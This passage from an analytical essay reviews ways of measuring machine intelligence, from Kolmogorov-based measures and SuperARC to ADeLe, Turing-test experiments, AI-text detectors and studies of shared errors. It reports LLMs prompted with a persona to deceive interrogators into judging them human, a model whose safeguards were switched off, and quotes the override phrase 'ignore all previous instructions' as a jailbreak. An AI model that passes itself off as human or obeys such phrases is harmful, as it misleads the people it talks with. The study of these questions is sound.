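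These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Their result doesn't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person ranks as more intelligent than a chess program. But it is hard to rule out the contrived machines without appealing to taste. Requiring the translators between machines to be short doesn't help much, because a contrived machine can reduce the other weights to a thousandth by making the corresponding descriptions about ten bits longer (2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.001). Leike and Hutter also point out that we would still have to choose the machine from which to measure the translators. They discuss a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to identify natural machines by how easily they can imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Picking the language that seems simplest to us would bring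 back the human point of view that the formula was supposed to remove.

Any single score for many tasks needs weights, so this problem isn't specific to Kolmogorov complexity. In the made-up case, the six rewards in the table are the same in either language, and the disagreement arises only when we combine them into a total.

### Giving the same test to people and programs

IQ tests are not a ready-made common yardstick for humans and machines, because a small program can do well on them. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to help develop a special battery of intelligence tests for a computer, and doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that someone already had. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, had described a program of about 960 lines,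 far smaller than Deep Blue, that did "quite well" on standard human tests.

An IQ score supports broad conclusions about a person but hardly any about the program. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, so their answers to a few number series and word puzzles are evidence of abilities that the test leaves out. Legg and Hutter note that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of routines for answering IQ questions. This is a safe assumption about people, but it's false for a program written to answer such questions, which they say could be "next to useless" outside the test.

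José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test keeps the style of IQ questions but replaces the human standard of difficulty with a mathematical one. It measures the complexity of each question by the length of the program that generates the answer and by how long that program takes to run. Including the running time makes the measure computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between one series that runs backwards through the alphabet and another that moves forwards two letters at a time, so it continues with g.

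Legg and Hutter report that the C-Test gave reasonable results with people. But a series such as a, d, g, j is simple only for someone who already knows the order of the alphabet; to anyone else it is four unrelated symbols. Its difficulty again depends on the reference machine, although here the bias is mild and easy to see.

Legg and Hutter objected to the C-Test mainly because the person or program taking it only looks at a series and never interacts with anything. They wanted a test that samples many interactive environments and rewards learning. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that constructing such a test is "not straightforward".

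In the same year, Javier Insa-Cabrera, David Dowe and colleagues reported a trial of this kind in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. People and a program moved around small artificial spaces and tried to collect rewards. The program did about as well as the people. It used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation.

It is much more plausible that the environments left out most of what people are good at than that Q-learning, which could not hold a conversation or plan a journey, is as intelligent as a person. People usually approach a new problem with a lot of knowledge about objects, other people and language. That knowledge is useless in an abstract space, but a program that never had it loses nothing. Removing everything familiar to humans therefore made the test less favourable to them without necessarily making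 it fair.

### A test based on compression

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Communications, presents a more recent test that applies similar mathematics to LLMs. It is based on the idea that understanding something means finding a short description that generates it. Someone who describes 010101010101 as "01 six times", rather than copying it out, has found its rule and can continue it. Hector Zenil of King's College London, who led the work, told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that he wanted an "agnostic" test because most tests judge LLMs by what an intelligent human would do.

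In the main task, the researchers gave each LLM 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. They sorted the answers into four groups. An answer can be a real formula, a list of the positions where the 1s occur, a plain copy of the sequence, or wrong. The score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of real formulas, lists of positions and copies. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the answers in that group are simpler than the sequences they describe. A perfect score is 1, while a model that only copies can't score more than 0.01.

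| System | Real formula | List of positions | Copy | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude-3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

ChatGPT-4.5 had the highest score of any LLM, although it never found a real formula. Claude-3.5 found six but scored lower because most of its other answers were wrong.

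The researchers also tested three forecasting models on predicting the last digit of binary sequences. When a sequence followed a recursive rule, Lag-Llama was right 70 per cent of the time, but TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50 per cent, no better than chance. When ChatGPT wrote programs to generate number sequences, most of the correct programs simply printed the sequence.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim that newer models often do worse. ChatGPT-5, ChatGPT-5.2, Claude-4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro all scored zero, below several of their predecessors. The researchers infer that models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around humans.

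The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. The best and worst LLMs differ by only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model scores higher for copying a sequence than for trying to find a rule and failing. A newer model could therefore lose points by attempting the harder kind of answer. Oddly, ChatGPT-5.2 got all 100 sequences wrong, while ChatGPT-4o-Mini could copy every one. This seems more likely to reflect what the models tried to do, or how the test recorded their answers, than the loss of an ability. Age also doesn't fully explain the pattern, since ChatGPT-4o scored zero too and is older than ChatGPT-4.5. The researchers checked that the scores stay stable when they resample the sequences, but that check doesn't show whether different instructions would change the scores.

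The perfect score in the first row is shared by AIXI, which nobody can run, and the researchers' own method. That method runs a huge number of small programs to see which sequences they produce, then combines short pieces to deal with longer sequences. It also supplies the complexity estimates in the scoring formula, so its score is not independent of the measure. The paper acknowledges that some of these techniques resemble a brute-force search through a giant look-up table of small programs, although it denies that this is true of the whole method. The resemblance matters because Block argued that a machine could pass a behavioural test using a look-up table without being intelligent.

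The researchers based the ranking on binary sequences because LLMs did much better when the test included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. They think LLMs probably did better because they had memorised well-known sequences. That is reasonable, but excluding whole-number sequences also removes the cases where LLMs find the most formulas. The researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well on such tasks either, so a score of zero doesn't place an LLM below a person. Zenil told Nautilus that systems built on LLMs had recently solved decades-old mathematical problems "in a very creative way", though he gives some of the credit to the symbolic tools connected to them. The test may still measure something useful about compression, but it's a poor basis for judging intelligence as a whole.

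### Choosing a human reference on purpose

According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), SuperARC takes its name and idea partly from ARC, an earlier set of puzzles by François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Zenil objects that this amounts to asking a system to behave as a human.

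Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system knew at the start and how much practice it had. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach any level of skill by adding built-in knowledge or training data. A comparison between a person and a machine is therefore fair only if we know how much prior knowledge and practice each has had. People can't set aside the knowledge they are born with, so Chollet designed his test, ARC, to rely on that knowledge and very little else. Following developmental psychologists, he says this knowledge includes a basic grasp of objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and simple geometry.

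Chollet also argued that any system's intelligence is general only within a limited range of tasks. Human intelligence is broad across the problems people face, and we have no experience of measuring any other kind of general intelligence. He therefore thought it better to say openly that a measure uses humans as its reference than to claim a universality that nobody can test.

The Q-learning result supports Chollet's first point, since it shows how little we learn from a test that makes human knowledge irrelevant. His solution, ARC, can show whether a machine learns efficiently from roughly the starting point that people have, but it can't tell us much about a machine that starts with different knowledge and learns other things quickly. ARC is carefully designed and fairly presented, but it is still a test of human-like intelligence.

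### Measuring what each task demands

Lexin Zhou and colleagues measure how much of each ability a task requires in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which Nature published in April 2026. They then measure how much of each ability a model can handle, rather than trying to reduce its intelligence to one number.

Their system, ADeLe, uses 18 scales covering abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, several areas of knowledge, and features of the task such as how unusual it is. Each scale has a written rubric defining its levels. *Scales++* (2025), which borrows most of these scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, describes how the ratings work. GPT-4o, an LLM, reads a question with one rubric at a time and rates the question's demand on that scale from 0 to 5. Turing's addition problem, for example, would presumably get a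 low rating for quantitative reasoning and a zero for understanding other people's minds.

The researchers measure how a model's success rate falls as the demand on a scale rises. The model's ability on that scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. For example, a model that solved nearly all tasks with a logical reasoning demand of 2, half of those at 4 and hardly any at 5 would have a logical reasoning ability of about 4. Repeating this for the other scales gives a profile, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) compares to a fingerprint.

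A profile can also predict success on a task that the model has never attempted. If all we know is that a model answered 70 per cent of a benchmark correctly, our best guess is that it has a 70 per cent chance of success on any new question, easy or hard. With ADeLe, researchers can rate the new question's demands. They train a separate program on these ratings, and on a rating of how hard the answer is to guess by luck, to predict whether a given model will succeed. Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power for new questions and for whole benchmarks that the predictor has not seen. This is a stricter check than most intelligence tests undergo, because a prediction about an individual task can turn out to be wrong.

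The profiles also help clarify the long-running argument about whether LLMs can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that both sides are partly right, because some reasoning benchmarks require only basic problem-solving while others require advanced logic and specialist knowledge. A model with an ability of 3 will seem to reason well on the first kind and badly on the second. Profiles also vary with a model's size, its model family and the way it reasons. This behavioural test can therefore distinguish kinds of intelligence if "kind" means a profile, but it isn't meant to identify mechanisms.

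ADeLe is neutral in a modest sense because its levels, as Zhou and colleagues emphasise, are not specific to any population. A level of 3 on one of its scales depends on the rubric and the tasks, and would stay the same if every person, or every other model, got better at those tasks. An IQ of 100, by contrast, means average for people, so it has no clear meaning for a machine.

The choice of scales still depends on human judgement. Zhou and colleagues say that an explanation of performance must rest on capabilities that are "meaningful for humans", and their list includes customary knowledge, social science and verbal expression. People wrote the rubrics and the benchmark questions, and the LLM that applies the rubrics was trained mostly on human writing. These choices are sensible for testing whether a model can do a job that people need done.

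They matter more if a task depends on an ability that people don't have. None of the rubrics would describe that ability, so the task might get low ratings on every scale, and the predictor would expect most models to succeed. If nearly all of them failed and one succeeded, the successful model's profile would not explain why. But researchers would at least see that the predictions had failed, and could look for a missing scale.

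## Experiments in which people judge who is human

French predicted that only a being with a human past could pass a rigorous Turing test. Turney's word counts cast doubt on that, but neither French nor Turney had an interrogator question a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 284 people, and two LLMs passed.

### Two conversations on a split screen

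Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with the human witness and a machine on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, and the median game had eight messages.

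The interrogator knew that exactly one witness was human. Some earlier experiments used only one witness, so an interrogator who judged every witness human would have let every machine pass. With two witnesses, the interrogator can also compare the machine directly with a person, which should make it harder for the machine to pass. In three-party games with older LLMs, interrogators had picked out the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

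The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychiatrist. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. If interrogators couldn't tell that ELIZA was a machine, they were probably guessing, and a good result for an LLM would mean very little.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The short version told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied recent news and facts about the game that a human player would know. The "persona" version added a character to play, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows a lot about internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose this character after trying five prompts and seven LLMs, so the results show how well a model can do with well-chosen instructions rather than how a typical chatbot would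 do.

The table gives each program's win rate, the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human.

| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
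| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

For Jones and Bergen, a model passes if interrogators do no better than chance at finding the human. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. The undergraduates played only 108 games against LLaMa with its persona, and picked it as the human in 45 per cent of them. That figure has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, so the students' real accuracy could have been as high as 64 per cent.

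GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this weakness, because interrogators judged it to be human 73 per cent of the time, well above chance. But if they had reversed all those verdicts, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time. People therefore noticed a difference between the two witnesses and took it as a sign that the machine was human. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also come across as more human than others, and a machine only has to do better than most of them. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

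Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 fulfilled Turing's forecast, about twenty-five years late. Turing had expected interrogators to identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time, and they identified GPT-4.5 correctly 64 per cent of the time. They still judged the real person to be the human clearly more often than they chose GPT-4.5.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers and games of exactly fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Compared with the shorter Prolific games, LLaMa's win rate fell by nine percentage points and ELIZA's by ten, so the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. But they still could not reliably identify the human when the other witness was an LLM.

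### What the interrogators looked for

Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing had imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, sums and chess. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation, and many said they just had a feeling.

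Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override the developer's instructions to the model. Few people did either, and those who did may have been better interrogators to begin with. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective strategies.

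Interrogators were also more accurate than usual when they judged a witness to be human because it lacked knowledge. One explained that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know." To pass as human, an LLM therefore has to hide its skill at arithmetic, like Turing's adding machine, and also most of its knowledge of chemistry, law and French grammar. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, not by showing their knowledge.

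Two comparisons in the table show how little the win rate depends on intelligence. GPT-4o and ELIZA did about equally well, although GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs and ELIZA can do neither. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent when it received a different prompt, although its competence stayed the same.

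The effect of the prompt shows a limitation of GPT-4.5. The model could write like a slangy teenager, but it didn't work out for itself that this would help when the short prompt instructed it to seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be worse at figuring out "what it would take to appear human-like".

A machine that reaches 50 per cent must seem more human than half of the people it meets, and Jones and Bergen argue that slang and typing errors alone couldn't achieve this. They are probably right that the model also needs to follow the conversation, since random slang would soon look strange. But the model was playing a character that the researchers had selected because it worked, while the people in these games were only being themselves.

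The researchers conclude that the test may measure humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. They add that it measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a person, or how badly it matches her idea of an AI, and that both ideas can change. If slangy, introverted chatbots became common, the persona that won in these games might start to lose.

### Judging one answer at a time

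*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* extended the imitation test from conversation to six tasks. Mengmi Zhang, Elisa Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then asked 1,916 other people to say whether an answer came from a human or a machine. They ran 72,191 of these tests. Nature Human Behaviour published the paper in 2026 under the title *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*.

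Three of the tasks were writing captions for pictures, giving the first word that came to mind after a cue word, and holding a conversation. The other three were naming the main colour of a picture, listing three things in it, and looking around it. For the last task, the researchers recorded people's eye movements and had programs predict where a person would look. Judges saw only the finished answers, half of which came from people, and could not ask questions.

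Zhang and colleagues summarise each task by averaging two percentages: how often judges recognised a human's answer and how often they recognised a machine's. An average of 50 per cent means that the judges did no better than guessing. The researchers also trained support vector machines, simple programs that learn from labelled examples, to make the same judgements.

| Task | Human answers recognised | AI answers recognised | Average for human judges | Average for trained programs |
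|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | higher than people |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | lower than people |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

The human judges' average scores are all close to chance, which could be because the machines imitate people well or because the judges are bad at telling them apart. For eye movements, it was at least partly because of the judges. When the researchers laid a set of eye movements over the wrong picture, people did no better than chance at spotting the mismatch, though they did notice when the "eye" stared at a single random point throughout. So people have little idea what natural eye movements look like, and a machine that fools them may still be quite unlike a person.

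Blenderbot, an older chatbot, is an even clearer example from the conversations. Human judges found it the hardest system to detect, and took its conversations with other AIs for human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they did conversations between two people (64 per cent). Yet it was the easiest system for the trained program to identify from single sentences, so those sentences had recognisable features that people missed even when reading whole conversations.

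In the abstract, the researchers claim that imitation ability showed "minimal correlation with conventional AI performance metrics". This is the most important claim for anyone who wants to use such tests to measure intelligence, but the evidence is narrower than the wording suggests. The researchers make the direct comparison only for captions, and they cite pairs of models rather than reporting a correlation across all six tasks. For example, a model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP on the standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing as human. Those measures, BLEU and CIDEr, score a caption by how much its wording overlaps with captions that people wrote. The disagreement is therefore between two measures of resemblance to humans, and it doesn't tell us how imitation relates to other abilities, such as mathematics.

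The general point still holds, and the researchers illustrate it well with a dog that is mostly hidden from view. If people mistake the dog for a wolf, a machine that makes the same mistake looks human, while one that correctly identifies the dog can be recognised as a machine.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a live game with an interrogator, a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. This time the judges identified the machine in every game. It sometimes identified itself as an AI when asked an unsafe question, and its replies differed from people's in length and speed. The researchers then asked the human players to imitate a machine, and the judges still identified everyone correctly, which fits Turing's expectation that a man would be bad at posing as a machine.

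Judges started making mistakes when the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 with a LLaMa model whose safeguards they had switched off. Over 188 games with this model, judges made fewer mistakes as the conversations got longer. Refusing to discuss a topic doesn't make a model less intelligent, so judges in the first version of the game were partly detecting company policy on what the model could discuss.

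### When the machine has to speak

No machine has passed a comparable test with spoken answers. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues tested nine systems that listen to speech and reply in speech. They recorded 28 volunteers talking to these systems in a studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, and added recordings of people talking to each other. Then 397 people listened to recordings in English or Chinese and judged whether the second speaker was human.

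The listeners mistook the nine systems for humans in 7 to 31 per cent of cases. They recognised real people 87 per cent of the time in English but 70 per cent in Chinese. The researchers made the test easier for the systems by removing dialogues in which a system identified itself as an AI, evening out the pauses, and leaving out many human conversations with interruptions because the systems couldn't imitate those.

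Li and colleagues asked other people to rate the recordings on 18 features. The systems came close to human speakers in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said, but did badly on rhythm, emphasis, emotion, and small noises such as breaths and "um". Even scripts of real conversations seemed less human when a speech synthesiser read them aloud.

These results show why Turing was right to keep voices out of the game. A system that passes in text but fails in speech is equally intelligent in both tests. As a test of intelligence, the speech version mostly adds back the vocal cues that Turing excluded. It is useful for companies that want natural-sounding assistants and for anyone worried about telephone fraud.

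### Experts and programs as judges

Better judges might make these tests more reliable, but the evidence about human expertise is mixed. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. In the speech test, listeners who were very familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the least familiar. Jones and Bergen found no effect of chatbot use or knowledge of LLMs on accuracy, though they relied on self-reports and did not specifically recruit experts. When Zhang and colleagues let judges practise and told them whether they were right, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

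Programs can do much better than human interrogators. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave a range of programs 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and had them pick the human witness in each pair. The human interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM from Anthropic, was right in 78 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76 per cent. GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates how likely an LLM would be to produce each word, did best, at 89 per cent.

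The averages hide how differently these judges work:

| Judge | LLM witness without persona | LLM witness with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |

The persona that fooled people also fooled the LLMs, which presumably judge by similar cues. It had little effect on GPTZero, but GPTZero classified ELIZA correctly only 59 per cent of the time, while both LLMs did so every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects LLMs, not AI in general. ELIZA's replies come from hand-written rules, so they lack the statistical pattern that GPTZero detects.

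The transcripts contained enough evidence to separate most of the LLMs from people, even when the LLMs were playing a convincing character, but the human interrogators didn't use it. The best detector measures word probabilities and doesn't analyse what the conversation means. So a human judge's failure to tell two witnesses apart doesn't prove that their behaviour was alike.

The best judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen text by those models in training. Hager and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier on some of the transcripts, and it scored 78 per cent on the rest. The detectors may therefore have learned patterns in the writing of particular models, in which case they would need retraining for each new one. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' trained programs did worse on AI systems that were missing from the training examples.

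Another experiment seems to contradict these results. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven chatbots question hidden players, who were either people or the same seven chatbots. The questioners could ask up to ten questions, and they detected a hidden chatbot in only 3 of 98 games. In all three, the hidden chatbot had received short instructions. No chatbot was detected when posing as a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and makes typing errors.

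The difference in format probably explains much of this. Hager's judges saw two witnesses and knew that one was an AI, whereas the Paris chatbots questioned one player at a time and could call everyone human. The Paris chatbots were also older models, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A judge that is bad at deciding whether a single stranger is human may still be good at picking the human from a pair, but people online usually meet strangers one at a time.

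### What a pass is worth

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who co-wrote with Jones) and David Danks defended judging machines by their behaviour in Nature in February 2026. They argue that we can't inspect other people's minds and credit them with intelligence because of what they say and do. They conclude that we should accept the same kind of evidence from a machine, and that its intelligence needn't resemble ours.

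The second part of this argument is easier to accept than the first. We do judge other people by their behaviour, but we also know that they have brains like ours and grew up roughly as we did. A stranger who can explain a joke probably understands many other things too. We can't assume this of a machine, as the 960-line program that did well on IQ tests showed. This is a reason to test machines more widely than people, but it doesn't justify ignoring their behaviour.

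If Chen and his co-authors are right that intelligence needn't be human-like, the Turing test is poor evidence for their own case. GPT-4.5 could solve the same problems when it won 36 per cent of its games as when it won 73 per cent, so testing it on those problems would be a better way to show that it is intelligent.

The philosopher Markus Pantsar objected in 2025 that deception is not intelligence. The game rewards deception, since the machine has to create a false belief while the human witness only has to be honest. In Turing's original version, the machine replaces a man who is also lying, so its score shows whether it lies as well as he does. Jones and Bergen had no human liar for comparison. Deceiving someone for fifteen minutes surely takes some ability, but ELIZA managed it in a sixth of the longer games just by being unlike what people expected of an AI. Pantsar therefore seems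 right that the score measures deception rather than intelligence, even if lying well often requires being clever.

These results fit Gonçalves's defence of Turing better than they fit a defence of the test as a general measure of intelligence. He argues that Turing chose conversation to answer critics who thought language was beyond machines. Those critics would have had to take GPT-4.5 seriously, because it kept up an unscripted conversation with strangers on topics the strangers chose.

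### How far French was wrong

Jones and Bergen's results don't refute French's prediction. He was writing about a rigorous test, in which the interrogator asks dozens of questions like the one about "Flugblogs", and nobody in these experiments ran such a test. The interrogators sent a handful of messages, mostly small talk. The results do refute a stronger claim, which French didn't make, that no machine could pass an ordinary five-minute or fifteen-minute game without having lived a human life.

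They do undermine his reason for predicting it, which was that questions about human experience would give a machine away. Such questions were among the least useful that interrogators asked. Jones and Bergen suggest that LLMs can easily imitate the answers because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Turney had found the same thing on a small scale.

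French's best remaining support comes from the word association task, which is close to his own examples. Human judges who saw one association at a time could hardly tell people from machines. A trained program that compared many associations did far better, and French's interrogator would similarly compare whole sets of ratings with an average. But some of the systems in that task were old and simple. One of them, Word2Vec, does little more than place words near each other if they occur in similar contexts. The program had also learned from examples of the machines' answers, which French's interrogator wouldn't have. And a difference in word associations could come from how developers train a model rather than from its lack of physical experience, such as breaking an egg or baking a cake. To settle this, someone would have to give a current LLM French's questions, poll a large group of people,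 and see whether the model's ratings fall outside the range of theirs.

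## Comparing how people and machines go wrong

A teacher who sees 105621 as the answer to Turing's sum can guess that the pupil forgot to carry a 1, which the pupil's total mark would not show. Correct answers reveal little about the method used, because every sound method produces them, whereas different faulty methods tend to fail in different places.

### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It uses Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic from the social sciences for how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. For two systems that have attempted the same items,

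$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items on which the two systems are both right or both wrong. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the share we would see if the systems made errors independently. If they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, c_exp equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they share 5 of their 20 errors, they agree on 70 questions and κ is (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.06. If they share 14, they agree on 88 questions and κ is 0.63, although their accuracy is the same.

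A high κ does not prove that two systems work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different procedures but always produce the same result. They treat a high κ as necessary for a shared method, which is a little too strong. Two clerks who both add column by column and occasionally lose concentration would make mistakes on different sums, so κ would be close to 0 although their method is identical. The measure works best when errors are systematic, which researchers can check by seeing whether people err on the same items as each other.

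### Image classifiers that failed alike

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. They compared the answers with those of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time. On ordinary photographs, both people and CNNs were right about 96 per cent of the time, which left few errors to compare. Most of the evidence therefore comes from altered pictures, including line drawings, silhouettes, and "cue conflict" pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

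The average results for the cue conflict pictures were:

| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a brain-inspired network. Its designers had called it the best current model of part of the primate visual system, partly because it predicted the firing of neurons in primates looking at the same pictures. Yet it shared most of its errors with ResNet-50, a widely used network, and hardly any more errors with people than chance would produce. The highest κ in the study, which measures how consistently two systems make the same errors beyond chance, was 0.793, between two convolutional neural networks with 18 and 121 layers.

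The κ between two people is only 0.331, so a machine with a κ of about 0.3 would match a person's errors about as well as another person does. Values below 0.1 fall far short of that and are good evidence that these networks recognised objects differently from people. Silhouettes were a partial exception, since the CNNs that were better at classifying photographs also made more human-like errors on silhouettes. κ does not show what the difference is, but Geirhos had previously found that CNNs of this sort rely heavily on texture, which would be a natural explanation.

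These networks are all at least six years old, so the table doesn't show how current systems see. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, made a related comparison using five later models that accept both pictures and text. One task was to judge from photographs whether towers of wooden blocks were stable. People were right only 66 per cent of the time. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, was slightly better than chance, and it was the only one of the five whose judgements were related to people's. Its judgements accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in individual people's answers, while the average human judgement accounted for 35 per cent. Unlike κ, this measure doesn't correct for accuracy, so some of the gap may be only because GPT-4V was worse at the task.

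### LLMs that choose the same wrong answer

κ records only whether an answer is right or wrong. In a multiple-choice test we can also ask whether two systems picked the same wrong option. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues did this for hundreds of LLMs and found substantial agreement between models that were both wrong. Two related models from Meta chose the same wrong option on 97 per cent of the questions that both missed. More surprisingly, a Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9 per cent, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models were also more alike in their errors.

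*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines the hardest questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of over 12,000 ten-option questions. All 37 LLMs tested got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about eight would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to each question. Instead, the number who chose it varied across the questions, spread fairly evenly from about eight to all 37.

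Some of this agreement may come from errors in the benchmark's official answers. Good models would then all choose the right option, and the benchmark would mark it wrong. This would also make accurate models look especially similar. But such errors can't explain much of the agreement between the Google and Writer models, which both failed on about 22 per cent of the questions. Those two models, and many others, more likely have similar training data or a shared ancestor.

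This effect makes asking several LLMs less like consulting several independent experts than it seems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, which is worse than the best single model (90.5 per cent).

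These comparisons suggest that LLMs from different companies resemble each other, as the CNNs did. But they don't show that LLMs differ from people. Examiners often write wrong options to tempt people, so people may well choose the same ones as LLMs.

### Predicting errors from training

The work described so far found errors first and explained them afterwards. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues started with what developers train an LLM to do, predicted which tasks should be hard for such a system, and then tested those predictions. They compare this to the way evolution explains human quirks, such as back pain and a love of fatty food, as a mismatch between what our bodies adapted to and how we now use them.

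LLMs first learn to predict text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in a task where probability should not matter. They expected the probability of the question to have a smaller effect.

Shift ciphers are a good test of whether a solver follows a rule or relies on what people usually write. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "close the door" ends in "epps" and "close the deer" ends in "effs". Decoding either message means moving every letter back one place, so the two are equally difficult for a solver who just follows the rule. But a solver who relies on what people usually write will find "close the door" easier, because it is the more common phrase.

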